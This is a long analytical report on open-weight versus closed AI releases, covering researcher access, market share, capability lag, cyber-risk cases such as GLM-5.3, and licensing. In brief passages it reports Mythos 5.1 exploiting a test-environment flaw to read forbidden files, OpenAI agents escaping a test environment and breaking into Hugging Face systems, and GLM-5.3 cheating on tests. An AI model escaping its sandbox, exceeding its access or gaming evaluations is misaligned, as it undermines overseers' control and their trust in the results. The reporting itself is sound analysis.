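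Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden ones could be narrower and affect fewer innocent users, which let the company release the model sooner. By this reasoning, the visible safeguards may block more legitimate work than the hidden ones weakened. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop such restrictions entirely.

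### What the visible restrictions still prevent

Anthropic has kept the restriction in later versions. It still covers distributed training, chip design and low-level programming for certain non-standard chips, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Claude Opus 5 now takes over these requests. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a refusal. It charges customers for these refusals even when they get no output, which it says is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards. It also says it sees few false alarms in this category.

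The visible biology restrictions probably affect more scientists than the hidden one did. In August Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The help page has much the same advice for the newer versions.

Anthropic also blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning and doesn't redirect them to another model. Developers can see a summary, but outside researchers who want to study how Claude reasons can't see the original text.

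Even the visible safeguards make the model difficult to measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, so anyone who could test only Fable 5 would have underestimated the improvement in the underlying model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards at any time, so a score may be out of date a month later, a problem Chen and colleagues ran into with GPT-4.

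The restriction on AI development also has a commercial motive. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was partly enforcing its ban on competing models and partly preventing foreign adversaries from catching up in chips and the software that runs them. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, as with OpenAI's silence about the size of GPT-4.

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, applied the precedent argument to these limits. It thought a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, but set "dangerous precedents" for less friendly companies that want to control what people can ask. However, Anthropic dropped the hidden limits within two days, after a protest that any company considering similar limits would have noticed.

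### Partial remedies and who controls them

A company can restore some access without publishing weights, for example by showing a few outside researchers far more than its customers see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5 before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators can test versions of a model with and without training to refuse harmful requests, which lets them measure the model's abilities separately from its refusals.

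In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In some ways this is better than having the weights, because researchers can't learn from the weights how a company uses its own models.

But Anthropic chose METR, and other researchers can't check METR's findings without similar access. Much of what they learn about such tests comes from the company. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, and readers have little else to judge it by. Partnerships also tend to leave out researchers who aren't yet well known. The students who recreated GPT-2, for example,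 wouldn't have been obvious partners for OpenAI.

Structured access can reach more people. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access to the company's most capable models for security professionals, with fewer of the blocks that stop ordinary users. Professionals apply for the level that suits their work, and Anthropic decides who qualifies. The company has a similar programme for the life sciences. These programmes let approved users do some of the work that the blocks would otherwise prevent, but they don't let researchers study the models' internal workings.

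Casper and colleagues describe ways for a company to let auditors run white-box tests without giving away the weights. Auditors could use a special interface or work in a secure building, with contracts to deter leaks. This could restore most interpretability research and the stronger safety tests. The company would still control who gets access unless a law or an independent body took over that decision.

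Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed why outside research matters when they got ChatGPT to reveal more than 10,000 passages memorised from its training data, partly by telling it to repeat one word forever. The work cost about $200 and needed only the public service, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' warning before publishing. But many companies forbid users to get round a model's safeguards, and researchers who do so can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Legal protection would help those who don't want to ask the company first.

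*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. It also asks companies to stop suspending these researchers' accounts, and suggests that universities or non-profits could help decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The proposal wouldn't give researchers more access to a model's internals, but it would give companies less power to choose who scrutinizes their models.

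Delayed release gives researchers the actual weights, but later. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in full after nine months, and in August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model the year before. Researchers can then do everything a download permits, and no company can take the model away from them. The delay is a bigger problem for safety testing, because by the time outsiders can examine the weights, the public may have been using the model for a year and the developer may have replaced it.

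The delay matters much less for replication. A company could keep its current models closed and publish the weights of each model when it is retired, which would have solved the problem with Codex. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists, but it would also have to let outsiders run those models before they could repeat an old experiment.

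## Whether closed models concentrate capability in a few companies

Hospitals, businesses and governments, like researchers, need a company's permission to use a closed model. Many supporters of open-source AI fear that a few companies will end up with power over all of them. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan wrote that who controls AI matters more than who builds the most capable model.

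This fear covers three kinds of control:

- Control over building frontier models. Whoever trains a model chooses its data and decides how it should behave, and everyone who builds on it starts from those choices.
- Control over use. The company decides who may use the model, at what price and for what, and it can change its mind.
- Control over judging safety. The company decides which dangers to test for and how much of the results to publish.

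A company can have one of these without the others. Meta decided what went into Llama 2, but by publishing the model it gave up most of its control over who used it.

### How withholding weights adds to this control

Withholding weights affects use most directly, because customers who dislike a company's rules can't run the same model somewhere else. Kostanyan gives an example from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. When staff there tried to reconstruct the attack, safeguards in the leading closed models misclassified the log analysis as hacking and blocked it. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A programme for verified security professionals, like Anthropic's, might also have solved the problem, but the company running it would still have decided who qualified.

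Any company with enough chips can offer a large open-weight model, so customers who can't afford to run one themselves can still choose between hosting companies that compete on price.

Control over building models depends less on whether companies publish weights. Published weights give other developers a head start, as they did for many government-backed projects outside the United States and China. But a team that adapts Llama or Qwen still can't train an equally good model from scratch, because that takes chips, data and experienced researchers, which published weights don't provide.

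DeepSeek built R1 without access to the weights of OpenAI's models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Marco Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) cites computing costs of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek's base model and $294,000 for a later stage that taught it to reason, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and trial runs, and some analysts doubt them.

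Closed release may gradually strengthen a company's control over model building through the data it collects. A company that hosts its model sees what customers ask for and how they correct the answers, and it can train its next model on this data. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines sees much less. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), training directly on user feedback could help closed laboratories pull ahead.

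Outsiders without the weights have to rely more on the developer's own tests to judge a model's safety. Governments can take back some control over these judgments by testing closed models themselves, without making anyone publish weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this, and its tests also help show how long a company's exclusive control lasts.

### How far behind open models are

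If an open-weight model can do everything a closed one can, withholding the closed model's weights gives its developer little power over users. The developer's power therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

AISI has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and closed models have always been the most capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind. AISI measured this by giving open and closed models the same tests, matching each open model with the closed model that performed most similarly, and counting the months between their releases.

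One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 were for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

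AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. In one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far over ten runs as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking. On this test, the lag of "four to seven months" fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

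The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models from most of 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not tell whether open models would match them as quickly. The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't optimize its setup for them.

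Others have estimated the lag for different abilities. The research group Epoch AI lists several estimates on its *Open-weight models* page. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved.

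| Source | What it compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
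| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates, because contamination may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

The lag used to be much longer. According to SemiAnalysis, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, though OpenAI had offered it through its API since March 2023. They matched GPT-4o in seven months. Since then the lag has mostly stayed at several months, though some open models have come closer. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and it cost twice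 as much.

### How much of the market three companies hold

A company can also have power over customers who could leave but don't. Kostanyan writes that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of language models through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and signed the July 2026 industry letter supporting them. Reflection would benefit if readers concluded from this figure that closed models were a danger.

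The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people in the United States who make AI decisions at their companies (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*). It asked what share of each company's AI work used each model, gave more weight to larger users, and compared the results with published financial figures. It estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, partly because Meta had not released a major new Llama model since April.

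The 88% is an estimate of spending, according to the Menlo report's notes on method, although Kostanyan and the report itself both call it a share of usage. Measuring spending instead of usage makes closed models look more dominant, because they cost more for the same amount of use. The survey was also ten months old when Kostanyan cited it.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranked first. Another venture capital firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, and its survey of 100 large companies put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. In both surveys, a few companies get most of the money, but their individual shares are uncertain. a16z also found that 81% of companies were using or testing at least three families of models, compared with 68% less than a year earlier. Most of them would therefore have alternatives if one provider raised its prices.

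In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Closed models accounted for 80% of its tokens and more than 95% of its revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models, which usually caught up with them in three to six months. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

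That estimate extrapolates from less than 1% of the market and assumes that customers should care only about price and test scores. They may also want reliable service, a supplier they can sue, or a model that doesn't come from China. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. But many of these customers could already have used better open models and hadn't done so, which doesn't fit the idea that customers depend on closed models because nobody will publish good weights.

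Users began to switch in large numbers in 2026. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 23% in July. Use of these models still almost tripled, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold. The other 77% includes some closed models from other companies. Even if all of it were open, the four companies would still earn about 64% of the revenue, given Nagle and Yue's finding that closed models cost six times as much as open ones.

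Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

It is harder to say how far low prices explain the wider shift. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, compares many models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But expensive models are often better, so a comparison between models can hide the effect of price. Another study, cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities. The second study is better evidence of competition because it follows changes over time.

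### Who gains when a company publishes weights

Even if customers moved to open models, large technology companies might keep their power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that even the most open model doesn't give outsiders the resources they need to build or run one at scale. They go through what these resources are:

- Computing. Developers mostly rent chips from a few cloud companies, and the standard software for training models works only on Nvidia's chips.
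- Data. Anyone can download large collections of web text, but filtering and combining them takes a lot of work.
- Labour. Companies pay many people, often badly, to label data and rate a model's answers.
- Programming tools. Most researchers use PyTorch or TensorFlow, which came from Meta and Google. The tools are free, but they make it easier for those companies to use outsiders' work in their own products.

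Widder and colleagues also argue that companies can use openness to strengthen their position. After the first Llama model leaked, many outside developers improved it, and Meta could use their work for free. Google published the code of its Android phone system, which attracted app developers and helped it compete with Apple. Even so, British regulators concluded in 2022 that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly. Widder and colleagues think openness is necessary for a fairer AI market but won't create one by itself.

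In August 2023, they said that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology companies could create and deploy large AI systems. That claim now looks too strong, because DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, which was a start-up, have since trained models close to the frontier.

Their point about computing has held up better. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while use of open models grew quickly. Cheaper models encouraged people to use more AI, which needs more chips whether the models are open or closed.

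Taboga's study of share prices suggests that open models may hurt smaller developers more than large ones. In the three days around the launch of Kimi K3, Zhipu AI lost 35.1% of its value and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, lost 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent lost only 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga thinks this is because Alibaba and Tencent also have cloud services, other products and existing customers, whereas the smaller companies depend on selling models much like Kimi K3. Chip shares were also falling that week and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating, so Kimi K3 may not have caused all of these losses.

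Widder and colleagues' objection is more convincing about who controls the building of models than about who controls their use. A company that runs Llama on Amazon's cloud depends on Amazon, but it can move the same model to another host. A company that uses Claude can get it only from Anthropic or a partner it has approved.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the AI governance researcher Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues count spreading control over AI development and use among the main benefits of publishing a model. A company can't take back weights it has published, even if it later changes its prices or rules. This can also protect customers who prefer closed models, because a provider that treats them badly may lose them to an open one.

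But Seger and her colleagues also thought that the risks of publishing some future models could outweigh these benefits. They suggested looking for other ways to get the same benefits in those cases. In *Democratising AI*, another paper from 2023, Seger and different colleagues distinguished giving more people access to AI from giving them a say in how it is governed. Publishing weights doesn't necessarily give people that say. When Meta published Llama 2, millions of people gained access to the model, but Meta alone had decided to release it.

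### What a lead of a few months is worth

If open models are four months behind, a closed company keeps exclusive control of any new ability for about four months. It can still stay ahead permanently if it keeps releasing better models before the open ones catch up. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

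The lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. In May 2026, the four-month lag on Epoch AI's index corresponded to about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the difference would double.

Most estimates also count from a model's release, so they leave out any time its developer spent using it privately. They don't show whether ordinary customers could use the model, either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so most people could not use the best closed model.

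A four-month wait for a comparable open model may not matter much to an academic who wants to study how language models work, but it matters more to a business whose competitors already have the better model. Customers who sign up for the closed model during those months may also stay after an open one catches up, because they have connected the closed model to their other software and trained their staff to use it. The company that sells it can therefore keep earning money and collecting usage data from these customers long after its lead ends.

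In computer security, a short lead can help people outside the company too. AISI treats the lead as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same hacking abilities and no safeguards. But defenders can use this time only if they have access to the closed model, so the company has a lot of influence over who gets to prepare.

A lead could also grow if a company used its best model to build the next one faster, or if its usage data made the next model much better. This hasn't clearly happened so far. Taboga wrote in October 2026 that the best closed models showed no visible tendency to pull away.

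How quickly open models catch up may depend partly on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusations remain disputed, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data. If open developers rely on closed models' answers, closed companies can slow them down by blocking such accounts and hiding the models' reasoning.

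Taboga also explains why copying answers may work badly for long tasks. Suppose a copied model has a small chance ε of departing from the original's approach at each step. Its chance of departing at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. If ε is 1%, this is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. The copied model has seen few examples of how to recover, because the original rarely made the same mistakes. This could help explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's long network attack than on the short tasks, though AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

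The lag also depends on whether a few developers keep publishing their best models. On 3 December 2026 Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. A customer who chose Ergo to avoid Chinese models would be almost twice as far behind. Many other customers could fall back by as much if Moonshot and the other leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

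## How open releases can also harm the research community

The way developers publish weights can also harm the researchers who depend on them. Developers might keep publishing out of habit after models become dangerous, or one reckless release might lead to restrictions on everybody. A large company might give a model away so that nobody funds its competitors. And people might get used to calling models "open source" when they can't fully study or share them.

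### Weights that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model or fix it for every user, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than 5 billion captioned web images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to over 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that people stop distributing versions of the model without safety measures where feasible. Runway, which had published the model, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without saying why, but other users put up their own copies.

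Researchers also lost a resource when LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and took eight months to publish a cleaned version. But Thiel could find the images only because the list was public, and outsiders cannot check the training data of a closed image generator this way.

Seger and colleagues' *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* explains why irreversibility matters more as models improve. When open-source software has a flaw, its developers can release a fix for users to install. Seger and colleagues doubt this would work as well for a very capable model, because people can keep using the old copy and society may be slow to adapt to what it can do. They recommend that developers assess the risks before publishing, including what the model could do after further training, and start with more limited access if they are unsure.

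A developer can't take back a published model, which is a reason to wait before publishing, but not always a good enough one. Suppose publishing a model is worth 1 unit a month to researchers, and six months of testing has a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would do 200 units of harm. If the developer waits, researchers lose 6 units, but the delay prevents 10 units of harm on average, so the developer should wait. If the chance is only 2%, waiting prevents 4 units of harm on average, and the developer should publish now. Waiting also prevents much less harm if somebody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

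Testing before release can't fully cover what people will do to an open model afterwards. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, discusses how governments will further train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi and turn them into cyber weapons.

These harms would matter less if developers stopped publishing models in time. When Shlegeris talked Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2, he worried that they might not stop. Since then, Meta and Alibaba have both withheld their strongest models after years of open releases, so the habit of publishing is not very strong when it conflicts with a company's interests. It may be stronger when other people suffer the harm. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open image models were "well past the first red line", because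 people use them to make sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. Developers have kept publishing these models.

Lambert strongly supports open models and pointed out that similar alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed. But he accepted that publishing text models might become morally grey beyond a certain level of hacking ability. Four months later, a Chinese company had to decide what to do with a model close to that level.

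### GLM-5.3 and the fear of a backlash

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen reported that the company wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards first, and to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

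Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The company also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a system, without human help. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. This difference could easily be due to chance.

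In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but added that the model could also benefit defenders.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers fear open ones. The software developer jyn noted this motive in *a year to fix security* but thought Anthropic was right. Others had also found the model, GLM-5.3, unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model 12 days earlier. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超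 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks, but the model also violated instructions in separate tests. The title of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, gives a reason to be careful with the model's scores. Z.ai knew about this problem and says on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that it limited the websites the model could reach in one test to stop it from cheating.

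Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. CAISI noted in its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if these resist manipulative prompts well. Stronger safeguards in GLM-5.3 would therefore have hindered casual users more than determined attackers.

The announcement alone added to the pressure for rules. The same day, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

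If warnings like these led to broad restrictions, much of the harm would fall on researchers who had nothing to do with GLM-5.3. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, for example, used small open models to study emergent misalignment. Such models are of little use for hacking, but a rule covering all open weights would restrict them too. Z.ai would bear almost none of this harm, so it has little reason to take it into account.

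It's hard to show that GLM-5.3 caused the pressure, though. An opinion piece from before the release, *when guardrails go wrong*, already accused closed companies of "dramatically accelerating their lobbying efforts" against open competitors. If governments were going to act anyway, Z.ai's release made little difference to researchers. A government that restricts harmless models because of a dangerous one is also partly to blame. Lambert wanted people to keep their fears about open models very specific so that concern about hacking wouldn't lead to a general ban.

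### How much danger one release adds

A model can be dangerous without making the world much more dangerous, because attackers may already have other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. They found that many studies of misuse had skipped this comparison. Their framework has six steps, and the evidence on GLM-5.3 covers most of them:

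1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how. With GLM-5.3, an obvious worry is a person of modest skill who uses the model to break into systems with unfixed flaws.
2. Estimate the risk without the model. Expert hackers could already write exploits, and anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was even close to Mythos at finding flaws, but an attacker also has to exploit them. In July, American and British testers found that the open-weight Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.
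3. Consider the defences that already exist. Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone still has to deploy the fixes, which jyn describes as the hard part.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes things worse. Tests of GLM-5.3 suggest a large increase in ability over earlier open models. But by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert took this as a point against banning open models.
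5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Defenders can run GLM-5.3 on their own code, and Hugging Face had used its predecessor to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already argued against concentrating on keeping the best models away from attackers.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, no company can monitor a downloaded copy, and a little over a month is not long to wait for evidence.

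GLM-5.3 probably made attackers considerably more capable, but nobody knows how much harm they have done with it. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk from automated discovery of software flaws but a lot from sexual deepfakes. Their judgment about software flaws was reasonable for the models of the time but was out of date by August 2026.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats Kimi K3's poor result as a sign that the threat may be overstated. But a poor result from an earlier open model means that GLM-5.3 was a bigger advance.

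Cost is also less reassuring than Lambert found it in April. He estimated that running a model like Mythos might take around 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which would keep it out of reach of most people who could download it. But he assumed 8 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.2 had 744 billion. Z.ai also released a smaller relative, GLM-5.3-flash, in September, and jyn's warning was mainly about how cheap such models had become.

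The framework has a weakness when many developers publish one after another. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the previous one, each developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰). A reckless release can therefore set a precedent even if it persuades no one that it was right, because the next developer's model then adds less risk. When Moonshot published a strong hacking model that November, it could point out that GLM-5.3 was already available.

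### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. As a precaution, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

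Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. But someone who downloads it still gets a model much better at hacking than any they could have got from Moonshot before.

Lambert guessed in April that a model learns most of its hacking ability by becoming extremely good at programming. If he is right, a developer can remove descriptions of attacks from the training data but can't reduce its hacking ability much further without making the model worse at the work customers want it for.

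This approach seems to work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than models with safeguards added later, and the filtering did not reduce their performance on other subjects. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

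Researchers are also trying to make published models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, but no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to a recent preprint described in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Many experts quoted there favour staged release, in which models start closed and become more accessible as developers establish that they are safe.

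Moonshot's compromise harms the research community much less than a closed release would. Security researchers get somewhat less help studying attacks, but everyone can still examine and modify the model. Other developers might be willing to copy the compromise, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still came close to the best closed models in general ability. The risk is that they copy it only superficially and treat 81% as safe.

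### Giving a model away to hold back competitors

An open release can help researchers and still be an attempt to keep other developers out. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board in an email about open-source strategy that he wanted to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". The email became public as evidence in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage.

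He gave the board two strategic reasons for such a release: it would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion less than two months earlier. Other evidence in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* suggests that OpenAI's leaders were quite concerned about open-source AI that year.

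The plan could work even if the free model was far from the best, as long as it was good enough that investors saw no point in funding another one. OpenAI would meanwhile go on selling something better. Researchers would get a useful model immediately but might miss out on stronger ones that a new laboratory would have published later. Zhang had described part of this effect as a benefit of openness, since researchers who can download a model don't have to rebuild it. That helps researchers who use the time and money they save for something new, but not a laboratory that never gets funded.

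OpenAI didn't carry out the plan at the time. It launched ChatGPT eight weeks after the email and published no language model weights until gpt-oss in August 2025. Meanwhile, Meta released Llama, Stability AI released a language model in April 2023, and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, partly by promising open models.

The smaller version of gpt-oss, which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, was close to what Altman had proposed, though much more capable than GPT-3. Its release didn't obviously frighten investors, and two months later Reflection raised $2 billion to build open-weight models. Other companies had already released many good open models, so one more from OpenAI probably made less difference than it would have in 2022.

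Altman's theory may still be partly right. Hedlin writes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors think free weights make for a worse business. But these developers give away their own weights, so their trouble doesn't show that a competitor's release hurt them. The email is good evidence of why OpenAI considered publishing a model in 2022, but it gives almost no reason to think that publishing it would have hindered any competitor.

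### What people expect from "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it published the model in July 2023. The licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. It also banned certain uses and forbade anyone from using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative objected that month that the licence was not open source because it restricted who could use the model and for what purposes. Llama also doesn't meet the definition of open-source AI that the Initiative adopted in 2024, because Meta doesn't disclose enough about the training data.

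Some of these terms directly affected research. Academics often train a small model on a larger one's answers, and for a year the licence didn't let them do this with Llama unless the small model was also a version of Llama. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and asked people to begin the names of such models with "Llama" instead. Later that year, it began excluding people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, from its licences for models that handle images as well as text. The exclusion also applies to Llama 4, so a researcher living in Paris can use someone else's product built on Llama 4 but has no licence to work with the model itself.

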